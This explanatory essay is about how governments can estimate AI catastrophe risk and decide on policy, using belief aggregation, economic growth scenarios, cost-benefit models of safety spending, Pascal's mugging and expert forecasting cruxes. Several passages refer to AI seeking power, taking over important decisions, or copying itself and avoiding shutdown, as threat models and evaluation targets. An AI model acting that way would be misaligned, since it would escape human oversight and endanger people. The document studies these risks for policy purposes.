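| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

The expert in the top row has all the relevant information and thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely. The expert in the bottom row has hardly any evidence and can't rule out much. A government would have good reason to fund research for the second expert but little reason to fund it for the first.

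The same approach might show what the sceptics and the worried group disagree about. Lohn, who gives their estimates as 0.1% and 25%, points out that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.05%, if the sceptics were about 50% certain that there will be no catastrophe and the worried group 0.15% certain. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. Nobody asked them, so this is just a possibility. Two more questions would show whether it is true: how strong is the evidence that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?

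Combining experts is harder. Suppose one is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain that there won't be one, and another is 20% and 80% certain. Neither admits any ignorance. Multiplying their numbers shows how far they agree:

- both expect a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- both expect none: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- they contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and divides the rest by 0.71, so Belief and Plausibility both become 4.2%.

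Dempster's rule combines 15% and 20% into 4.2% because it assumes that the experts have independent evidence, and here each of them brings strong evidence against a catastrophe. If they had read the same articles and judged them differently, the rule would count those articles twice. For that case Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which for a yes-or-no question without ignorance is the same as the geometric mean of odds. It gives about 17%. Most AI experts have read much of the same work, so 17% is probably closer to what two such people jointly believe.

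The result also depends on how the analyst interprets the experts' remaining 85% and 80%. If these represent ignorance instead of confidence in a good outcome, the combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. An analyst who has only the original 15% and 20% can therefore report a Belief of 3%, 4.2% or 32%.

Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming, and says that no rule is always best and that some produce paradoxes. In a famous example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that it is concussion, and each leaves 1% for a brain tumour. Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors allow. Lohn also accepts that Belief and Plausibility are still guesses about something nobody can measure, and that analysts have had much more practice at giving accurate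 probabilities. He uses Belief and Plausibility mainly to make people's views clearer.

Nobody can count what remains unknown about superintelligence the way they can count the unseen faces of a die, so the choice between 70% and 99.6% ignorance is itself a guess. The formula for probability also leaves out everything the expert doesn't know. In the bottom row of the table above, it gives 25% because it uses only the 0.001 assigned to catastrophe and the 0.003 assigned to no catastrophe. Splitting the remaining 0.996 evenly between the two would give 49.9%.

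A high Plausibility is also easy to misread. For the expert who has hardly any evidence, catastrophe has a Plausibility of 99.7% and a future without catastrophe has 99.9%. Both numbers are large because the expert knows so little, which is a reason for caution about Lohn's suggestion that alarmingly large values might motivate more aggressive policy. The two extra questions are still worth asking, and a briefing can report the answers in words without combining them in a formula.

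### Extreme scenarios need a mechanism

A scenario doesn't need a probability, so its author can avoid all this arithmetic. The 2025 Dallas Fed chart by Wynne and Derr shows a drawback of that freedom. It includes lines for abundance and extinction, though Wynne and Derr gave both little weight. They explain only briefly that abundance follows if machines become able to produce everything, and extinction if machines turn malevolent. Neither line comes from a model, so readers can't tell what would have to happen first or what evidence should make them take it more seriously. Output per person is also a strange way to show extinction, since it is undefined when there are no people.

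Economists have worked out how something like the abundance line could come about. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which machines can replace workers. At present, companies can accumulate machines but not people, so the supply of labour limits growth. If machines could do everything that workers do, then in the simplest model

output = A × machines + B × workers

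where A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Even if A never changes, machines that build more machines make output grow exponentially. If A also increases, growth keeps speeding up.

Land and other natural resources would slow this down, but perhaps not by much. Suppose they earn 5% of income and machines eventually earn the other 95%. In Trammell and Korinek's model, long-run growth is the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that doesn't go to machines. With progress of 1% a year, growth would rise from about 1.5% a year when machines earn a third of income (1% ÷ 0.67) to 20% when they earn 95% (1% ÷ 0.05).

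Trammell and Korinek don't say how likely this is, but a sceptic can dispute specific points in their models, such as whether machines will ever replace workers in building more machines. The models also show why "abundance" is a misleading name for the good extreme. In them, workers' share of income falls towards zero and wages may rise or fall, so output per person could soar while people who live on their wages get poorer.

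The extinction line also has a better-developed mechanism than malevolence. In Carlsmith's six-premise argument, the AI seeks power but doesn't have to hate anyone. A reader who dismisses the line because evil machines seem absurd hasn't yet considered that argument.

### When the model limits how extreme a scenario can be

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, provides the model that the Dallas Fed chart lacks. It describes modest, substantial and extreme change in the American economy by 2030, without assigning probabilities. In each scenario, the model multiplies the share of work that AI can affect by the share of that work for which people use it. Under substantial change, AI can affect 30% of work and people use it for 40% of that, so they do 12% of all work with AI. The model then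 calculates the effects on output, incomes and jobs.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

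In the extreme scenario, nearly 18% of workers from office, professional and other cognitive jobs would be unemployed. Workers as a whole would earn about as much as they would have without AI, so almost all the extra income would go to the owners of capital.

Still, the scenario is extreme only by the standards of this model, which leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes no rapid progress in robotics. The model also limits how much AI can speed up its own improvement. AI helps with research, but physical tasks slow that research, and the model omits some of the ways research could lead to more automation. Even under extreme change, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues say that their model "cannot generate the singularities" of some earlier growth models and that its estimates of AI's effects on innovation are probably too low.

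A reader who sees only the chart could easily take 15.4% as the highest growth AI might cause. Korinek and colleagues make this misreading more likely by comparing their extreme scenario with accounts such as *AI 2027*, which go much further. In the extreme scenario, AI does a little less than half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the model doesn't include disasters.

It helps to check whether any settings of a model could produce a disputed outcome, because if none could, its absence from the results is no evidence that it won't happen. The paper is useful for a labour ministry planning for the next few years, but it can't show whether an intelligence explosion or human extinction belongs in the range of outcomes.

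### The middle scenario is not a forecast

When forecasters present three scenarios in order of size, readers tend to treat the middle one as the likely one. Korinek and colleagues call their scenarios illustrative and think nobody can yet rule out any of the three. But they also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. When they put the answers into the model, the median result was a GDP 8.6% higher than without AI, close to the 8.3% in the substantial change scenario.

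This shows where the public's median lies. It also makes the middle scenario look like a forecast the public has confirmed, but respondents disagreed a lot. The middle half of the results ran from 3% to 19%. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time at all, even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to cut the time by at least half. Only 3,259 people answered all the questions the calculation needed. The researchers used values from the substantial scenario for several things the survey didn't ask about, such as how many new tasks AI creates for workers.

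The middle of a set of scenarios also depends on which ones the authors include. If Korinek and colleagues added a fourth scenario in which AI also automates physical work and research, the middle would move to between substantial and extreme change, even though the evidence had not changed. An even number of scenarios at least leaves readers without an obvious favourite. Authors who believe one scenario is the most likely should say so and give its probability.

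### Putting probabilities on scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for probabilities in its survey of economists, which the Chicago Fed published as a working paper in March 2026. On average, the economists gave a 38.6% chance to slow AI progress by 2030, 47.4% to moderate progress and 14.0% to rapid progress. Their median forecasts for annual GDP growth from 2025 to 2029 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one.

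Weighting these three forecasts by their probabilities gives about 2.5%, which was also the economists' median forecast when they weren't asked to assume a scenario. They gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress but expected the economy to absorb it slowly. Many mentioned how long factories took to benefit from electricity, and others an ageing population or shortages of energy and chips. Someone who heard only the 2.5% might wrongly conclude that economists expect AI to stay much as it is.

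The institute combined people's ranges in two ways, one of which can hide disagreement. Suppose three economists forecast growth of 1–3%, 2–4% and 8–12%. Taking the median of the low ends and the median of the high ends gives 2–4%, which includes none of the third economist's range. The other way is to draw a curve for each person's forecast and average the curves, which keeps a third of the weight between 8% and 12%. The institute used medians for its main results because earlier research suggests they are more accurate, and it used the averaged curves to show the full spread.

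The spread is wide if AI progress is rapid. In that case, the economists' median forecast is that 55% of American adults will be working or looking for work in 2050. The averaged curve also gives roughly a one-in-seven chance that the share falls below 45%, which would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce. A briefing that quotes only the median would make the decline look manageable and leave out the outcome a government would most need to prepare for.

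The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated where the uncertainty comes from. For GDP growth around 2030, 79% of the variance (a measure of spread) came from individual economists being unsure what would happen within a given scenario. Another 16% came from economists disagreeing about the same scenario. Nearly all of the remaining 5% came from each economist's uncertainty about which scenario would occur. Disagreement about how likely each scenario was accounted for only 0.3% of the variance. So most of the uncertainty about growth would remain even if everyone knew how capable AI would be in 2030.

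That result has some weak points. Economists may imagine different AI systems when they read "rapid", so some of their apparent disagreement about economics may really be about AI. The institute had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, and it left out the 11% to 21% of economists, depending on the question, whose answers implied impossible distributions. It also treated any growth above 10% a year as 10% when it pooled the forecasts, although some AI experts in the same survey expected much more. The institute accepts that its scenarios may miss the most extreme views about AI progress.

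Scenario names such as "rapid" and "extreme" can't be compared across studies. The AI in the institute's rapid scenario outperforms humans even at most physical tasks and is far more capable than the AI in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Yet the economists expected growth of only 3.3% a year in the rapid scenario, while growth in the extreme scenario averages about 7% a year from 2024 to 2030. The economists could assume that people would be slow to use the new AI, whereas in the extreme scenario people use it for 60% of the work it can affect. A chart of both scenarios should show capability and use separately, or better AI will appear to slow economic growth.

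## Choosing what to do when the range stays wide

A government can't wait for forecasters to agree on whether the risk is nearer 0.12% or 20%, because carrying on as before is also a choice. The usual method is to compare a policy's expected value with its cost. Economists have tried this for AI, and their answers range from spending nothing to giving up most of the world's consumption.

### What lowering the risk is worth

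The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts with the value of about $10 million that American agencies give a "statistical life" when they write safety rules. The figure values small reductions in risk across many people, not a particular person's life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

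Jones assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of the next ten years. Nobody has measured how much spending can lower that risk, so he assumes that too. In his main case, half of the risk remains no matter how much people spend, and each year's worth of GDP spent halves the rest. The first year's worth lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and the second lowers it to 0.625%.

He then looks for the point at which one more dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of safety. His answer is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Future generations count for nothing in this result. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

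| Assumption changed | Yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count, but only as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

In 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, the recommended spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was zero in a third of the runs. Gilson (2026) reports for Stanford's business school that Jones concludes the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

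But the percentages look far too high for the inputs. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. At $10 million per life, lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000, and removing the entire risk would be worth $100,000. Jones's formula appears to compare the benefit with one year of spending rather than all ten. If all ten years count, his main case justifies no spending, and 15.8% would be right if the risk were 10%. The simulations use the same formula, so their average is also too high.

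### How effective the spending has to be

The general argument still holds after this correction, but it depends even more on what the money achieves. On Jones's assumptions, spending $1 billion would prevent about 40 expected American deaths, a benefit worth $400 million. But extinction would also kill the other 96% of humanity, so the same $1 billion would prevent almost 1,000 expected deaths worldwide, at about $1 million each. That is a good investment for a government that values a foreigner's life at at least a tenth of an American's.

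The first projects might also achieve much more than Jones assumes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an estimate that the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. In a field that small, some of the best projects may still lack money.

A simpler calculation, which doesn't require guessing how returns diminish, finds how much spending must lower the risk to be worth its cost. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs each American $8,500, so it must lower the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. A programme that costs $1 billion a year comes to about $30 per American over the same period, so it must lower the risk by only 0.0003 percentage points.

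| Risk without the spending | Share that 1% of GDP a year must remove | Share that $1 billion a year must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Impossible | 3% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 8.5% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.85% | 0.003% |

These figures count only Americans alive today. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, even without any special concern for the distant future. For AI, the argument is convincing if the risk is around 1% and the money does some good, but it doesn't justify very large budgets if the risk is around 0.01%.

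### When the danger comes with rapid growth

Jones's calculation assumes that AI will be developed. Growiec and Prettner also ask whether society should build it. They compare two futures. In one, people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over all important decisions and consumption grows by up to 40% a year, but the takeover may kill everyone immediately.

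With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3% a year, the chance of extinction that society should accept depends almost entirely on how much extra wealth improves people's lives. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should accept a chance of up to 45%. If wellbeing instead approaches a ceiling as consumption rises, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, society should accept only about 1 in 100,000.

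That lower limit depends on an assumption about how far people today live above a minimum level of consumption, at which the model treats life as worth no more than death. The published results imply that people consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which puts them so close to the ceiling that growth can hardly improve their lives. If they consumed 100 times the minimum, the acceptable risk would be about 0.5%, hundreds of times higher.

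Growiec and Prettner also calculate that avoiding a 10% chance of extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, even when wellbeing has no ceiling. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the assumed growth is so fast that giving up seven-eighths of consumption sets people back by only about seven years. The 87.5% is also the most that would be worth paying to remove the risk completely. Setting a budget would require an estimate of how much spending reduces the risk, which they don't provide.

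Besides building this AI or doing without it, society could pause deployment to work on safety. *The AI Dilemma*, an online essay, extends an earlier model by Jones to include this option. It also allows for growth from sources other than AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk because people who turn AI down then give up less.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugger

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they think God probably doesn't exist, because belief offers a chance of infinite happiness. Any chance above zero, multiplied by infinity, is still infinite. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in some arguments about extinction. In these arguments, extinction is so unimaginably bad, because it prevents all future lives, that preventing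 it is everyone's top priority, however unlikely it is.

The problem arises even when the payoffs are finite. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet anyway, claiming to have magical powers and promising to repay him the next day with extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). He values the money in his wallet at one happy day, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, compared with one for keeping the money, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

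Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. He worried that an AI built to maximise expected value would let such remote possibilities dominate everything it did. Assigning the mugger's promise a lower probability doesn't help Pascal, because the mugger can always promise more. A better reply is that Pascal has no reason to think handing over the wallet makes a vast reward more likely than keeping it does, since some other magician might reward him just as generously for refusing.

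Philosophers haven't agreed on a probability below which people may ignore an outcome, but people sensibly guard against some very unlikely ones. Airlines work hard to prevent crashes, although a serious accident on any one flight is very unlikely. Such an accident is still about a billion times more likely than the mugger's magic. The 2022 tournament's median estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from AI experts, both thousands of times higher than Chappell's threshold of one in a million. Even if the superforecasters' estimate is a thousand times too high, the probability is about 4 in a million, which is still above that threshold.

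But even when a risk is large, a given project may have little chance of reducing it. On Jones's assumptions, $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in 8 million. *Pascal's mugging*, a reference article for the effective altruism community, compares work on AI safety with voting. One vote almost never decides an election, but millions of votes do. Many safety projects could likewise add up to a large reduction in risk, whereas a million people who gave the mugger their wallets would almost certainly still get nothing.

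Counting only people who are alive today also limits how far tiny probabilities can dominate a decision. If we value each of the world's 8.2 billion people at $10 million, removing a 1-in-10-quadrillion chance of extinction is worth about $8. This doesn't answer another objection from Narayanan and Kapoor. They note that a 1% risk to billions of lives would justify drastic measures even if future people didn't count, but they think nobody has good grounds for the 1%. Their objection is that the evidence is weak, so it would apply just as much to an estimate of 20%.

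### Are the stakes astronomical?

Some philosophers do count future people, which makes the estimated value of reducing extinction risk far larger. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) examines an example of Bostrom's in which a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁶ future lives of 100 years each. Bostrom concludes that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives.

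Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives matter as much as present ones, but objects that humanity has to survive every later century too. To have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would need an average risk of only about 2 in a million per century. Many people who share Bostrom's concern put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, and nobody alive today can do much about the risk a million centuries from now.

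Preventing one catastrophe also brings less benefit when other dangers remain. Thorstad starts with an estimate that a $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes would save a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5. When he includes a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. The best global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100.

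In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows that a more dangerous world doesn't necessarily make safety work more valuable. Suppose every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century in both cases, because when the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel out.

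The stakes become astronomical again if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. Surviving this century then secures a future worth about 10,000 centuries, so lowering this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 200 centuries instead of a tenth of a century. Someone who expects a safe superintelligence to protect humanity from all later dangers has a reason to expect such a drop in risk, though Thorstad thinks the idea lacks good support.

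*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, argues that assigning humanity a very high or very low chance of lasting a billion years would be overconfident. It also suggests that even a constant risk could be much lower than 0.1% a year. If annual risks of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, humanity's expected future is 5,500 years, the average of 1,000 and 10,000. Averaging the two risks first would give only about 1,800 years. Uncertainty about the risk therefore makes the expected future longer, but still far short of a billion years.

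This dispute matters a lot to a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets, but much less to a government, which can justify precautions by the risk to its own citizens' lives. Shulman and Thornley add that democratic governments can't base policy on the argument from future lives, because doing so would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

### Rules for people who distrust the numbers

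Following a precautionary rule means restricting an activity that might cause grave, irreversible harm, without waiting for proof. This suits the risk of extinction, since nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. But restrictions can also do grave harm. Halting AI development might delay cures or give the lead to a less careful developer. Applied consistently, the rule may therefore forbid both halting development and continuing it.

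The opposite rule is to restrict AI only after someone has shown that it causes harm. Narayanan and Kapoor lean this way in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, though they accept that precaution is sometimes justified. They recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software because it might help criminals, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

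They also admit that waiting can lead to harm. When computer worms first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and earlier government action might have reduced the damage. Software companies eventually fixed many of the weaknesses, but nobody could repair the damage after extinction. Waiting for demonstrated harm is therefore sensible only when society can survive the damage and repair it.

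Sarma and colleagues propose a middle option, basing security policy on demonstrated capabilities. An AI model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if it isn't on sale and nobody has used it to hurt anyone. Policies on jobs can follow the labour market, but governments need years to set up retraining and better unemployment benefits, so they have to start before the jobs disappear.

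People who can't agree on probabilities can also look for measures that work tolerably well in every future they take seriously. Sarma and colleagues recommend technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track their progress, and forums for international cooperation. These would be useful whether AI transforms the economy in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements that take effect immediately make sense only if powerful AI is coming soon.

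### The costs of preparing too early and too late

A common argument for acting early is that preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and officials may write rules in a panic. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, governments will have paid for testing laboratories and trained staff some years before they needed them, but will have put them to other uses in the meantime.

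Sarma and colleagues also give the case against acting early. Money spent on speculative dangers can't help with present ones. Badly designed rules favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and obstacles to open-source AI leave power with a few developers. Restrictions can also stop people from using AI for defence, for example to find security flaws before criminals do. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because they build up slowly and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Taken to extremes, the argument for acting early would justify almost any amount of spending on safety.

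People who argue for early action because a missed danger would be worse than a false alarm are right about some policies, and their critics are right about others. The argument favours early action when a false alarm would only leave some laboratories underused. It does little to settle whether to ban the development of more capable AI, because a false alarm would then deprive people of years of medical and economic progress. Anyone who makes this argument should therefore name the policy and estimate how much would be lost if the danger turned out to be small.

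### Funding evaluation or halting development

Suppose a government is considering two measures for the next ten years. It could spend $1 billion a year on experts and laboratories that test new AI systems for dangerous abilities, join an international halt to the development of more capable AI, or do both.

The figures for this example are invented. Testing costs $30 per person and removes 1% of the risk of extinction, because it sometimes leads a company to fix a dangerous system. The halt costs $42,000 per person. Of this, $17,000 is lost income (2% of GDP for ten years), and $25,000 is the value of about five weeks of life that each person loses because medical advances come later. The halt might cut the risk in half. It might also raise the risk by a tenth, for example if secret projects replace public ones. With $10 million per life, the net benefit per person is:

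| Risk without either measure | Testing | Halt that halves the risk | Halt that raises the risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −$20 | −$41,500 | −$42,100 |
| 1% | +$970 | +$8,000 | −$52,000 |
| 10% | +$9,970 | +$458,000 | −$142,000 |

By expected value, neither measure is worth its cost if the risk is 0.01%, though testing loses very little. At 1%, testing is clearly worthwhile, but the halt is worthwhile only if it removes nearly half the risk, as hoped. If it removed a quarter, it would lose $17,000 per person. At 10%, a halt that works is by far the better measure, so most of the argument should be about whether it would work.

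A strict precautionary principle favours both measures at all three levels, because even 0.01% is a hundred times Chappell's threshold. A milder version, which requires a measure's benefits to bear some relation to its costs, would reject the halt at 0.01%. Neither version gives a clear answer if the halt might make extinction more likely.

The **demonstrated harm** rule allows testing at every probability level, because testing restricts nobody and may produce the missing evidence. It rules out the halt at every level until AI has done serious damage, which is the right decision at 0.01% but could be fatal at 10%.

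**Doing tolerably well everywhere.** Testing never loses more than $30 per person, but if the risk is 10%, testing only reduces it to 9.9%, which few people would call tolerable. One way to take this into account is to minimise regret, the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. If a halt would halve the risk, the regret from only testing is about $448,000 at 10%, while the regret from halting is $41,500 at 0.01%. Someone who wants to keep the largest regret small would therefore halt. If the government thought 10% too far-fetched to consider, the same method would favour testing, so the choice of scenarios can determine the answer.

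Testing can also improve the decision about the halt, a benefit the table leaves out. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, and a halt would halve it. Halting without knowing which is true gains $208,000 per person on average. A government that knew the answer would halt only at 10% and gain $229,000 on average, so the knowledge is worth about $21,000. The test results have this value only if they arrive in time and the government acts on them, but even a 1% chance of that would be worth about $200, seven times the price of the testing.

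### Testing a policy against both low and high risk

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI in an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*. They think a policy's effects are as uncertain as the risk, so an analyst may not know whether a restriction helps or harms. They prefer policies that remain useful even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They call measures such as risk research and accident reporting "no regret" policies because these would help whatever happens with AI.

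Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest example concerns biological weapons. An attacker who gets advice from an AI still has to obtain materials and equipment. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers, which stops some attackers whether or not they learned their methods from an AI. A ban on powerful models protects nobody once a copy leaks, and Narayanan and Kapoor think openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. These are good reasons to fund such defences first, but weaker reasons to oppose a temporary restriction, since a few months could be enough to repair the most important weaknesses, as they partly concede in their 2026 essay.

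Narayanan and Kapoor require a policy to help if the risk is negligible, and the commenter on their 2024 essay wanted it to help if the risk is high. Most of the no-regret policies do some good in both cases. But a policy can do some good when the risk is 10% and still leave nearly all of the danger in place, as testing does in the example.

Their advice to promote competition and open AI models may do harm if the risk is high, since by their own account it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. As a safeguard, they want governments to be ready to change course. Governments can withdraw subsidies and competition rules, but changing course works badly once thousands of people have downloaded a model. Releasing a very capable model openly therefore needs more evidence of safety than a decision officials can reverse.

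A government could also prepare for a halt without ordering one, by agreeing with other countries on how to verify it and passing a law that specifies who may order it. These preparations would do little harm if the risk is low and could save a great deal of time if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor would worry that such powers tend to grow, and they ask people who favour restrictions to say where they would stop. The law could partly address that concern by making any halt expire after a few months unless the legislature renews it, and stating in advance what evidence would justify a halt.

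## Revising the range when new evidence arrives

Lawmakers who want to say in advance what evidence would justify a halt need to know how much a new result should change their estimates. A modest result that nobody expected may change them a lot more than an impressive one that everyone expected, which should hardly change them. Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change.

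### A worked example

Suppose that in mid-2025 you were undecided between two views of AI progress. On the fast view, AI would be doing most AI research by 2030. On the slow view, that would take decades. You gave the fast view a 20% chance and the slow view 80%, so the odds were 1 to 4. You also picked a milestone, which was that before 2027 AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. You thought this had a 60% chance if the fast view was right and a 10% chance if the slow view was right. (All these figures are invented.)

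When the milestone happens, you multiply the old odds by the ratio of those two chances:

new odds = 1/4 × (60% ÷ 10%) = 6/4

Odds of 6 to 4 mean a 60% chance that the fast view is right. If 2027 had arrived without the milestone, the ratio would have been 40% ÷ 90%, and that chance would have fallen to 10%.

Before the result, you should have seen a 20% chance of ending up at 60% and an 80% chance of ending up at 10%, which averages to the 20% you started with. Anyone who expects next year's news to make them more worried on average should already be more worried. It helps to write the two chances down beforehand, because people tend to remember having expected whatever happened.

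A second milestone of the same kind counts for less, because once AI has solved one famous problem, it is likely to solve another soon even under the slow view. If the chance of this is now 90% under the fast view and 60% under the slow view, the ratio is only 1.5, and the probability of the fast view rises from 60% to 69%. Multiplying the odds by six again would wrongly raise it to 90%.

The estimated risk of catastrophe changes even less. If the risk is 10% on the fast view and 2% on the slow one, the first milestone raises the overall estimate from 3.6% to 6.8%.

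### What would change the two sides' minds

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out which future events would change people's minds about the risk of AI catastrophe. Its adversarial collaboration brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried specialists. Many of the specialists belonged to the effective altruism community or were recommended by Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. For eight weeks the participants read, argued and made forecasts, and by the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

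Their estimates hardly converged. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. (The 0.1% and 25% that Lohn quotes are the starting figures.) Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

These estimates cover only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with fewer than a million people left or almost no economy. An AI that took permanent control and kept billions of people alive would not count.

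The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger dispute. They looked for events that might happen by 2030, and estimated the risk of catastrophe if each event did or didn't happen. The institute illustrates how informative a good crux was with a worried person who puts the risk at 25% and has a question with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% might have a different question that would change his estimate to 3.4% or 0.4%. At least half of each group had a question about that informative.

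The best question for both groups together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

That figure is so small partly because a gap in percentage points mostly reflects the worried person's estimate. Suppose the evaluator does find such abilities, and a worried person goes from 20% to 25% while a sceptic goes from 0.12% to 0.6%. The sceptic's estimate is now five times as high, and the ratio between the two estimates has fallen from about 170 to about 40, but the gap has grown from 19.9 to 24.4 percentage points.

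The two sides also wanted different evidence. The worried group's best questions were mostly about alignment and alignment research. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted evidence of AI seeking power or of new lethal technologies. Near-term economic effects and many of the usual capability milestones were weak cruxes. Both groups had a stronger crux in whether their own peers would change their minds, probably because that would suggest something surprising had happened.

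The groups were much closer on other questions:

| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

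"Severe harm" here includes extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. So the sceptics were far from confident that AI would turn out well. They thought the danger was spread over many centuries, while the worried group expected most of it before 2100. One sceptic thought governments should respond the same way whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

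### Three cruxes and their signs

Sarma and colleagues sort the disagreements among forecasters into three cruxes:

| Crux | Question | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can current methods, scaled up, reach AGI? | AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own |
| Diffusion | How fast will capable AI change society? | Workers lose jobs to AI, and productivity rises |
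| Takeoff | How fast will capabilities grow once AI improves AI? | AI substantially automates more than half of AI research |

One proposal is for planners to treat the signs for capability and takeoff as triggers for revising any assumption that AGI is far off. The sign for diffusion, which matters most for workforce policy, may come years after the others.

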